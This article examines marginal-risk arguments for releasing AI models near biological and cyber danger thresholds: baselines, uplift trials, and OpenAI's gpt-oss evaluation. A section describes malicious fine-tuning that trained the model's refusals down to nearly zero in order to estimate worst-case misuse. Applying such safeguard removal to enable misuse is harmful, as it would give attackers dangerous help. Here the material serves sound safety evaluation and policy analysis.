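# Marginal risk as a reason to release AI models near dangerous capability thresholds

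## What marginal risk is and how it supports a release decision

Marginal risk is the additional harm caused by releasing an AI model, compared with not releasing it. AI companies use the concept when a model might help somebody make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They test such models before release, and some models score close to the level at which the company's own policy requires strong protections. The company must then choose whether to release the model, protect it more heavily or hold it back. One common reason for releasing it is that the people who would misuse it can already get similar help elsewhere.

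OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in August 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of language models that anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported that attackers could not retrain the larger model to reach the danger threshold that the company's policy sets for biology and cybersecurity, and that on most biological tests some existing open model already came close to matching the larger model. The OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that both findings contributed to the decision to release.

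### The terms

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards, meaning measures that limit misuse or theft of a model: refusals, monitoring, access limits, security. The threshold that mattered for gpt-oss comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe harm, by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model has "High capability" if it significantly increases existing routes to such harm. In biology, that means giving a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 would allow. (These are the definitions of April 2025. OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the policy, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).)

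The extra help the novice gets is an example of uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. If a dangerous use comes to light after release, the developer cannot add protections to copies already downloaded or revoke access to them. Wallace and colleagues gave this as their reason for emphasizing comparison with existing technology more than OpenAI had in earlier releases.

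Three kinds of risk need separate names. Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a model, without comparison to anything else. Residual risk is what remains after the developer has applied safeguards, and it has a long history in safety engineering. Marginal risk is a difference between two expected harms:

*marginal risk = expected harm if the model is released − expected harm in a comparison world where it is not*

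The baseline is the world used for comparison. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI organisations increasingly rely on marginal risk, while other industries assess risk before and after safeguards.

An invented example shows how much the quantities can differ. Suppose 100 criminals a year attempt a certain cyberattack with an existing open-weight model. Each has a 2% chance of success, and a success costs the victims $50 million. Expected harm is 100 × 0.02 × $50 million, or $100 million a year. A developer then releases a somewhat better model. Forty of the criminals switch to it and succeed 2.5% of the time, while the other sixty keep using the old one. Expected harm becomes (60 × 0.02 + 40 × 0.025) × $50 million, or $110 million a year.

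The forty do $50 million of harm with the new model, which is its absolute risk. They would have done $40 million of harm without it, so the marginal risk of the release is $10 million. If the developer had kept the weights private, with safeguards that stopped thirty-six of the forty, the residual risk would have been $5 million.

The size of the marginal risk depends on the baseline it is measured against. The example uses a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. The figure would be larger with a pre-AI baseline, which excludes modern AI systems.

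### The argument and its two uses

Written out as premises, the case for release runs as follows:

1. Capability comparable to the new model's is already available.
2. The people likely to misuse the new model can get the existing alternative, and would use it.
3. So releasing the new model adds little expected harm.
4. A small addition of harm is acceptable given the benefits of release.

If all of this holds, the developer may release the model even though its absolute risk is large.

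Different steps need different kinds of evidence. Capability tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss help show whether comparable models are available. They are much less useful for predicting what misusers would do, and small changes in that behaviour can change the marginal risk a good deal. If the new model in the example were easy enough to use that it attracted twenty people who had never got the old one to work, their attacks would add another $25 million. The marginal risk would rise from $10 million to $35 million even though the model's measured ability had not changed. The last premise is a value judgement, which developers usually support by pointing to benefits such as research, competition and wider access. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes safe open-weight models as public goods that let many people work on both AI development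 and safety.

Companies use this reasoning to decide whether to release a model at all, and whether to weaken a model's safeguards because a rival has released an equally capable model with less protection. OpenAI reserves the right to weaken safeguards for this reason if it finds, among other conditions, that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. The invented example shows why this can be attractive. Suppose the thirty-six criminals whom the safeguards stop go back to the older model. Dropping the safeguards then raises the expected harm done with the company's own model from $5 million to $50 million, but raises total expected harm only from $101 million to $110 million.

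In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) say that assessing marginal risk is sensible in general, but they have doubts about making comparisons with competitors. An argument can justify releasing a model without justifying weaker safeguards, because a company can release the model and keep its safeguards.

### Where the argument came from

Marginal risk reasoning took its present form in a dispute over open models in 2023 and 2024. Several studies had claimed that open models could help people make bioweapons, run disinformation campaigns or write phishing emails, and some policy proposals would have restricted the release of weights. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), a group based largely at Stanford and Princeton, objected to how these studies framed the question. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* argued that the critical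 question was how much open models increase risk relative to closed models or older technology such as search engines. It pointed out that studies in which a language model produced "dangerous" biological information had not acknowledged that the same information was on Wikipedia. It also argued that the bottleneck for disinformation is distributing false text rather than writing it.

They took the limited evidence of marginal risk to mean that policy needed better analysis behind it, not that open models posed no risk.

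Two months later Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out what that analysis should contain. The 25 authors came from universities and non-profits, and also from companies with a stake in openness, among them Meta and Hugging Face. They borrowed from threat modelling in computer security and proposed six steps for any given type of misuse:

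1. Identify the threat: who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would carry out the misuse.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Collect evidence of marginal risk, asking whether open models merely duplicate an existing danger or create one that current defences cannot handle.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the new part of the risk, since defences change too.
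6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper then applied the steps to the automated search for software vulnerabilities and to the digital alteration of pictures into sexual images without the subject's consent.

| Step | Finding software vulnerabilities | Altered intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states | Individuals and online groups targeting acquaintances or public figures |
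| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws | Photoshop and face-swapping came first; people used one Telegram bot to make over 100,000 images of women |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders running the same tools first | Platforms remove images; a non-profit coordinates takedowns |
| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Vast numbers of images; adapted models let non-experts target specific people |
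| Ease of defence | Language models also improve defenders' tools | Models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can contain them; action against specially adapted models is feasible |
| Main assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the tools, and invest in using them | Misuse of models already released will continue whatever safeguards later models have |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for vulnerability detection but considerable for intimate images. They reached these opposite conclusions from the same properties of open models, so the framework is not built to favour release.

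A finding of low marginal risk holds for particular models at a particular date. The reassuring answer on cyber risk is now dated, because it assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Constantin reported that by August 2026 OpenAI's Astra had come near the company's "Critical" cyber threshold, the level above High. Astra is not an open model, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. Something similar happened in biology. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology.

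More broadly, they found the risk analysis incomplete in six of seven earlier misuse studies and concluded that research was too thin to characterise the marginal risk of open models across several types of misuse. They noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. Such a study fails to show an increase in risk, but it doesn't establish that there is none. A developer who relies on the premise that release adds little harm therefore needs evidence for it, which gaps in other people's studies do not provide.

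Those gaps have been slow to close. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

Kapoor and colleagues also wrote that their framework was not a complete one for release decisions. It has no method for weighing the benefits of openness against the added risk, it leaves out what society loses when a developer withholds a model, and it cannot address dangers nobody has thought of. The six steps can test whether a release adds little harm, but not whether that small addition is acceptable.

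### How the US government used the concept

The US government examined the question through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a report on models with widely available weights. The NTIA asked for public comment in February 2024, received 332 responses and published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) that July.

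Commenters mostly agreed that marginal risk was the right approach. Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla endorsed it, as did the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had no open models of its own. NTIA adopted it and defined it more strictly than most. A risk counted as marginal only if it was greater for powerful open-weight models than for similar closed-weight models, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines or smaller AI models, and additional to the risk from open weights already in circulation. The agency included the last condition because nobody can "un-release" weights, so a restriction works best on models that are not yet out. Under the same condition, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk can accumulate.

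NTIA's main conclusion was that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, compare open with closed models as an early warning, and consider intervening once "the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". This is one way to fill the gap Kapoor and colleagues had left, but the test is hard for regulators to meet and gives developers little guidance on how cautious to be. NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may arrive only after its release.

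NTIA used marginal risk to decide whether the government should treat open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model faces a different question. NTIA warned against confusing the two, because the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

Within a year the approach was nearly standard. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk. The 2026 report presents marginal risk as only one approach among others.

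### The case for thinking at the margin

Defenders have a strong argument that a release decision should be judged by the harm it can change. In the invented example, criminals would do $50 million of harm with the better model, but refusing to release it prevents only $10 million, because they would do the other $40 million without it. A policy that counted the whole $50million against release would overstate the protection gained by refusing, and might give up real benefits as a result. For dangers that predate AI, such as cyberattacks, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise favours limits on the increase in risk over limits on the total. The argument makes less difference for dangers that AI would create from nothing, such as a system escaping human control, because the baseline there is close to zero and the marginal risk is nearly the whole risk.

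The other main defence is that marginal risk is easier to estimate than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little data for calculating a model's absolute risk. Williams and colleagues argue that a comparison can still be meaningful when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. They cite European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) offers a comparative method for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system but cannot establish the right answers to check either one against. Neither example fits a model release exactly, because a new process replaces an old one, whereas a newly released model joins those already in circulation, and people can use them all.

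The comparison also leaves some of the difficulty in place. If the expected harm in the comparison world is *B* and release would multiply it by *k*, the marginal risk is (*k* − 1) × *B*. A developer can learn something about *k* by comparing models, but the marginal risk also depends on *B*. In the example, *k* is 1.1, an increase of 10%, so the marginal risk is $10 million if *B* is $100 million and $1 billion if *B* is $10 billion. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* makes the same point by noting that a 5% rise in deaths is far worse for heart attacks than for shark attacks, and it recommends stating any increase in absolute terms.

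To call an increase small, a developer needs some estimate of the harm that would occur anyway. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each step of an attack without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then works out what the models add.

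## Choosing what to compare the model with

The same test result can make a model look dangerous or nearly harmless, depending on what the developer compares the model with. In an invented example, a developer writes 100 problems about planning a dangerous laboratory procedure, and novices solve 60 of them with help from its new model. The developer then gives the same problems to similar novices with other tools, and to experts.

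| Who attempts the problems | Problems solved | Lead of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with search engines and textbooks | 20 | 40 |
| Novices with the best AI model of 2023 | 28 | 32 |
| Novices with the developer's previous model | 45 | 15 |
| Experts without AI | 50 | 10 |
| Novices with the best open-weight model | 57 | 3 |
| Novices with a rival's closed model, safeguards removed | 62 | −2 |

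A novice using the new model can solve three times as many problems as one using search engines and textbooks, a gain of 40 problems in a hundred. The gain over the best open-weight model is 3 in a hundred. Both figures are correct, but the first measures what AI as a whole has added to search engines and textbooks, while the second measures what this release adds to the help people can already get.

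### What each comparison measures

Experiments with human participants usually compare people using the model with people using only internet search and textbooks. This comparison measures how much AI adds in total to what a person can do, which helps a government decide how much to worry about AI in general. It is a poor guide to a single release, because somebody planning an attack today could use an existing AI model instead.

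Comparing the model with human experts helps show whether a novice with AI could do work that used to require scarce training. An expert's score doesn't estimate what would happen without the release, because a misuser usually has no virologist to call on. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of biology questions that had expert scores. The experts could search the internet but could not use AI or ask colleagues, and they had 15 to 30 minutes per question. They would presumably have done better with more time or an AI assistant. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that researchers need to be more rigorous and more open about human baselines in general.

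Comparing models with experts has also become much less useful for showing that a model is safe. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, companies could until recently help rule out biological risks by showing that models did worse than experts on tests. Models now do better than experts on most of them.

The developer's own previous model is the most convenient comparison, since the developer has full access to it. Anthropic made this comparison for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's evaluations, participants in a virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. The improvement is 2.3 failures when measured against Opus 4.6, but only 1.3 against Opus 4.5. A small improvement over the previous model is reassuring only if the previous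 model was safe to release.

A developer can instead pick a date and compare every later model with the technology of that time. OpenAI's High threshold in biology refers to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic used 2023 for its first assessment of a model, before safeguards, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so a 2023 baseline, unlike a 2021 one, may already include a capable chatbot.

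The remaining option is to compare the model with those of other developers. Rival closed models are often the most capable, but their owners control access to them. Open-weight models are usually somewhat weaker, but someone who wants to misuse one can download it, remove its refusals and keep it. They are also easier to compare with because any developer can run its own tests on them, as OpenAI did when assessing gpt-oss. For a rival's closed model, a developer may have to rely on what the rival has published. Williams and colleagues point out that this information may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different test methods.

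### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reduce these options to two types, pre-AI and post-AI, according to whether the comparison world includes modern AI systems. In the invented example, the lead of 40 uses a pre-AI baseline and the lead of 3 a post-AI one. (Their own example of a pre-AI world is one with 2023-level technology, which shows that "pre-AI" is a loose label.)

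Williams and colleagues reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent in specifying which type of baseline they used. In 2025, Microsoft counted the open-weight models available at the time, which is a post-AI baseline. Meta asked whether a model made possible something that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not. Amazon's policy referred to "publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search", which Williams and colleagues thought might include other AI models.

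Amazon's later practice points the other way. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe a trial in which the company gave its comparison group a traditional search engine and no AI model. Readers of the policy alone could not have known this. (Policies also change: Anthropic, in its system card for Mythos Preview, describes a move to a third version of its own.)

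The same vagueness affects capability thresholds. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many thresholds refer to increasing human capabilities without specifying whether the human in the comparison already has AI. Suppose the developer in the example must add safeguards if a model raises a novice's score by 10 problems or more. The new model far exceeds that threshold if the baseline is search engines, but falls well below it if the baseline is the best open-weight model. With the second baseline, the same threshold therefore permits a much more capable model without added safeguards.

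Alaga and Chen worry about a general shift to post-AI baselines, because each new model can then look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about risk factors, and be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes too high.

Stating the baseline is the easiest of these, but publishing results against both baselines would be better. In the example, a regulator would learn from the 3 that stopping this release achieves little, and from the 40 that the models already in circulation may need attention.

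### When a capability counts as available

A post-AI baseline contains the models that are "already available", so somebody has to decide which models those are. The table assumes that every novice who might use the new model could and would use the open-weight one instead. Suppose only a share *p* of them would, and the rest would fall back on search engines. The comparison score is then an average of the two groups:

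*comparison score = 57p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 37p*

If a share *p* of people would use the open-weight model, the baseline is 20 + 37*p* and the new model's lead is 60 minus this, or 40 − 37*p*. The lead is 3 if everyone would use the open-weight model, 21.5 if half would, and 36.3 if only one in ten would. A judgement about availability can therefore move the lead almost all the way from its value against a post-AI baseline (3) to its value against a pre-AI baseline (40).

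Williams and colleagues give two reasons why *p* may be well below one. Misusers may not know that a dangerous model exists, or which of several models is the most dangerous, and may just use a famous one. They may also find it hard to switch, because an open-weight model can need expensive computers and some skill to set up. Switching is likely to be hardest for people used to a closed model that runs in a web browser.

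An open-weight model that only experts with costly hardware can run is available to a state or a well-funded group, but hardly at all to a lone novice. A developer assessing the risk from novices should therefore not assume that every novice has it. Availability can change even if the model doesn't, for instance if a hosting company starts to rent out access cheaply.

Closed models raise a different problem because their safeguards can vary by user. Anthropic released one of its 2026 models in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. For a rival developer, the relevant comparison is with what a misuser could extract from Fable 5, since almost no misuser can get Mythos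 5.

How much help a closed model gives a would-be attacker depends on how well its safeguards work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse from the models of 2025, despite safeguards. They were answering test questions, so the result doesn't show that they could have got help with a whole attack, but it does suggest that a closed model can belong in the baseline to the extent that its safeguards fail. In the invented example, the rival's closed model beats the new one by two problems when the rival's safeguards are off. If those safeguards worked perfectly, a novice would have only search engines, and the new model's lead over the baseline would be 40 problems.

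The comparison also calls for caution when the new model has open weights, because the owner of a closed model with weak safeguards can still repair them. METR relies on this when it suggests that companies could release closed models between large trials and tighten the safeguards if a trial finds a problem. Its suggestion excludes releases that cannot be rolled back. An open-weight release is permanent, so a developer who justifies one by pointing to a rival's weak safeguards is relying on a problem the rival may later fix.

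### Measuring the pre-AI baseline

Researchers estimate uplift over a pre-AI baseline with controlled trials. They usually assign people at random to two groups, one with AI and the internet and the other with only the internet, and give both the same task. The difference in the groups' performance is the uplift.

Gupta and colleagues recount that the two biology studies of early 2024 that found no significant advantage were small. RAND's trial had 15 teams, and OpenAI's had 100 people. More recent trials have used better models and produced very different results depending on the task.

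The uplift can be large on written problems. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The laboratory trial had a much less dramatic result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Without an instructor, the novices attempted tasks that modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the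 76 without it (6.6%).

AI may still have helped. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

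So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models don't have a huge effect on novices, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

Planning trials fall in between. For its 2025 models, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The comparison group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Gupta and colleagues report that people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the comparison group, and those using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The groups were small, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

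Amazon's trial was far larger, with 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, including 139 in biology. The participants were non-experts, and most had a little relevant coursework. Some planned with only a search engine, some had an unreleased Amazon model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

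Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. They found material uplift only in the radiological scenario, and none in biology. Amazon then added safeguards, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The biology result shows why a comparison group is useful. Overall, the AI-assisted biology plans were not materially better than those people produced with a search engine. The graders rated the instructions in 19% of the AI-assisted plans as expert-level or better, which would sound alarming without that comparison.

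Two things may explain much of the difference between these trials' results. First, chatbots are well suited to written questions, but laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. Participants in both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Second, people are not very good at using the models. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often outscored novices using them, and in the laboratory trial 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. As people get better at using the models, uplift could rise even if the models stay the same.

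The comparison group is hard to keep free of AI. Hong and colleagues blocked all known AI tools on the network and on participants' devices, including the AI summaries in search results, and banned messaging so that nobody could ask for outside help, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted to occasionally using AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials and repeatedly heard about shifting baselines of this kind. AI is now so common in ordinary work that it is difficult to define a normal person without it, and even more difficult to recruit one.

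Experts can also misjudge the pre-AI baseline. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group would complete the core laboratory tasks, nearly twice the actual share. METR considers measuring what novices can do without AI one of the trial's main benefits, because it had been a major point of disagreement.

Trials are slow, though. This one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Its results describe models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

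A trial that compares a new model only with an internet-only group cannot measure uplift over a post-AI baseline. It also needs a group that uses the best model already available. METR notes that adding a model is straightforward once the participants are in place, so one trial could in principle measure uplift over both baselines.

Detecting a small difference requires very large groups. Suppose the figures in the invented example were the percentages of people who completed a task. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a trial would need about 20 people in each group to distinguish 20% from 60%, but about 4,200 in each to distinguish 57% from 60%. A developer who compares its model with a close rival in a small trial and finds no significant difference has therefore learned very little.

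### Fixed and moving baselines

Whatever the developer puts in the baseline, it must also decide whether to update it. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members in 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out the choice without settling it. (It used "marginal risk" only for comparisons that change over time. The term here covers fixed baselines too.)

A fixed baseline provides a clear standard that stays the same from one model to the next. The Forum saw three drawbacks. A company that keeps to the baseline may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and it may be unable to keep to it for long without industry-wide or international standards. The baseline also does not reflect changes in the world unrelated to AI. This last point is fair, because if laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, for example, the danger from a novice changes even if every AI model stays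 the same.

A moving baseline reflects such changes, but it allows risk creep, in which small increases in risk add up over many releases. It also lets an irresponsible developer shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model.

This choice is separate from the one between pre-AI and post-AI baselines. A company could set a fixed post-AI baseline by measuring all its later models against the best AI models available on a certain day. This baseline would account for existing AI, and a later release by a careless rival could not lower the standard. As far as the Forum's survey shows, none of its members had adopted one. The Forum suggested a different compromise, in which developers commit to safety standards at least as strict as those prevailing in the industry and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same.

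Defenders of moving baselines can point to GAMAB, a European transport rule that Williams and colleagues cite. The abbreviation stands for "globalement au moins aussi bon", or "globally at least as good". Its moving baseline is attractive because the standard for the next train rises as trains become safer.

A post-AI baseline for misuse tends to work in the opposite way to the transport rule, because it consists of the most dangerous models people can already get. As those models become more capable, the next developer may release something more dangerous and still report little marginal risk. A closer equivalent of the transport rule would compare a new model and its safeguards with the best-protected model of similar ability.

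Biosecurity research is a closer parallel to AI development. Williams and colleagues note that if several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more to be fairly low, whereas a new pathogen would bring new risks. But those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight, so regulators already help to control the existing risk that serves as the baseline.

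## How OpenAI measured the marginal risk of gpt-oss

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models, one of its own closed models and human experts. Earlier assessments of open models had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tried to measure how dangerous an attacker could make the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

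### The questions and the assumed misuser

The researchers asked how capable gpt-oss was compared with existing models, and whether it surpassed them in biology or cybersecurity. They also asked how much its scores could rise with stronger methods, and how easily others could apply those methods after release.

In the model card, OpenAI asked two questions that bear more directly on the decision to release gpt-oss. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to High capability in biology or cybersecurity, which would make it dangerous regardless of what else was available. The second was whether its release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, which would add to the risk they already posed.

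OpenAI assumed a misuser with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Collecting the data for such a model and knowing how to train on it are harder than paying for the computing. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which the blogger thezvi priced at $4.2 million to $8.4 million in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*.

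The assumption of a skilled misuser is relevant even though the High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, because a skilled person can alter a model once and publish the result for novices to download. People had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

METR pointed out that the assumption leaves out a case where a biology start-up with more resources retrains the model heavily for its own work and then releases the new weights, which a misuser could start from.

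### Malicious fine-tuning

In malicious fine-tuning, a developer trains a model further to estimate the most harm someone could do by misusing it. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities.

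For biology, they then trained it to search the web while reasoning, answer specialist questions and find mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. They used the same training system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They did not release the altered versions.

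The study also produced some evidence about cutting biology from the original training data, a safeguard that fine-tuning does not simply reverse. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biosecurity text and roughly halved the amount of data drawn from several biology datasets. If this had worked well, gpt-oss should have been worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way, but the two did about equally well. Wallace and colleagues thought this might mean that attackers would gain little by restoring the missing data. It also suggests that the cuts gave little protection.

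### Results in biology

OpenAI used four internal biology tests. The tacit knowledge test has multiple-choice questions whose answers are obscure to anyone outside the field or without hands-on experience. A set of long-form questions, which OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, covers the stages of creating a biological threat. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can identify what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI created for this study, tests the same skill on unpublished procedures that scientists had used themselves.

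The open-weight rivals were DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The closed model was OpenAI's o3, with its refusals removed. The table gives the scores Wallace and colleagues reported, in per cent. Only o3 and the fully fine-tuned gpt-oss had a web browser.

| Model or group | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
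| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss, fully fine-tuned | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored more than three times the expert estimate on the long-form written questions, but only about half the expert figure on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can work out why an experiment failed. This weakness is relevant to the High threshold because a novice without a supervisor would presumably need a lot of help with failed experiments.

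The expert figures do not all describe a typical expert. On tacit knowledge, 80% is the score of the experts' most common answers combined, while an individual at the 80th percentile scored 63%. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored between the two. On TroubleshootingBench, 36.4% is the 80th-percentile score among 12 scientists with doctorates. On ProtocolQA, 54% is an 80th-percentile score according to the paper but a consensus score according to the model card. The median expert on that test scored 42%, still well above gpt-oss.

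o3 did better than the fine-tuned gpt-oss on all four tests, by 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench, but by only 1.2 on tacit knowledge and half a point on the long-form questions. (The text of the paper puts gpt-oss one point ahead on tacit knowledge, but its chart shows it 1.2 points behind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, uses the figure from the chart, and the model card also ranks o3 first.)

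Compared with the best other open model on each test, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 1.1 points higher on tacit knowledge, 4.4 higher on ProtocolQA and 7.3 higher on TroubleshootingBench, but 5.3 lower on the long-form questions. The researchers found the lead on TroubleshootingBench statistically significant. That test has 52 questions, so the lead amounts to about four more correct answers.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests covering dangerous pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting and rare expert knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In SecureBio's wider assessment, which included long design tasks and manual attempts to draw out dangerous help, o3 was ahead in reliability and depth.

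The lead of 3 to 5 points is uncertain. For R1 with browsing, OpenAI used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that appeared to be built on R1, and it acknowledges in the model card that this introduced some uncertainty. The tests are also fairly short. The virology test had 101 questions, so any score between 30% and 70% has a standard error of 4.5 to 5 points from the choice of questions. Averaging four tests and giving every model the same questions both reduce the noise, but the true difference could easily be a few points larger or smaller.

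### Results in cybersecurity

Fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity. The researchers kept the professional-level capture-the-flag challenges out of the training data and used them as a final test. The model improved only slightly on these, within the margin of error, and OpenAI reported that it scored 3 percentage points below o3.

Harder tests used five simulated computer networks, in which a model had to link several steps into a complete attack. Without hints, every model scored zero, including o3. The paper implies that hints led to some successes, but the model card says that no model solved a network even with them.

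Wallace and colleagues gave several explanations for the small gain. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model made no attempt to browse the web 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling its tools or giving up on promising approaches too soon, which had little to do with hacking. Other techniques, such as training on successful solutions from a stronger model, added no more than four percentage points.

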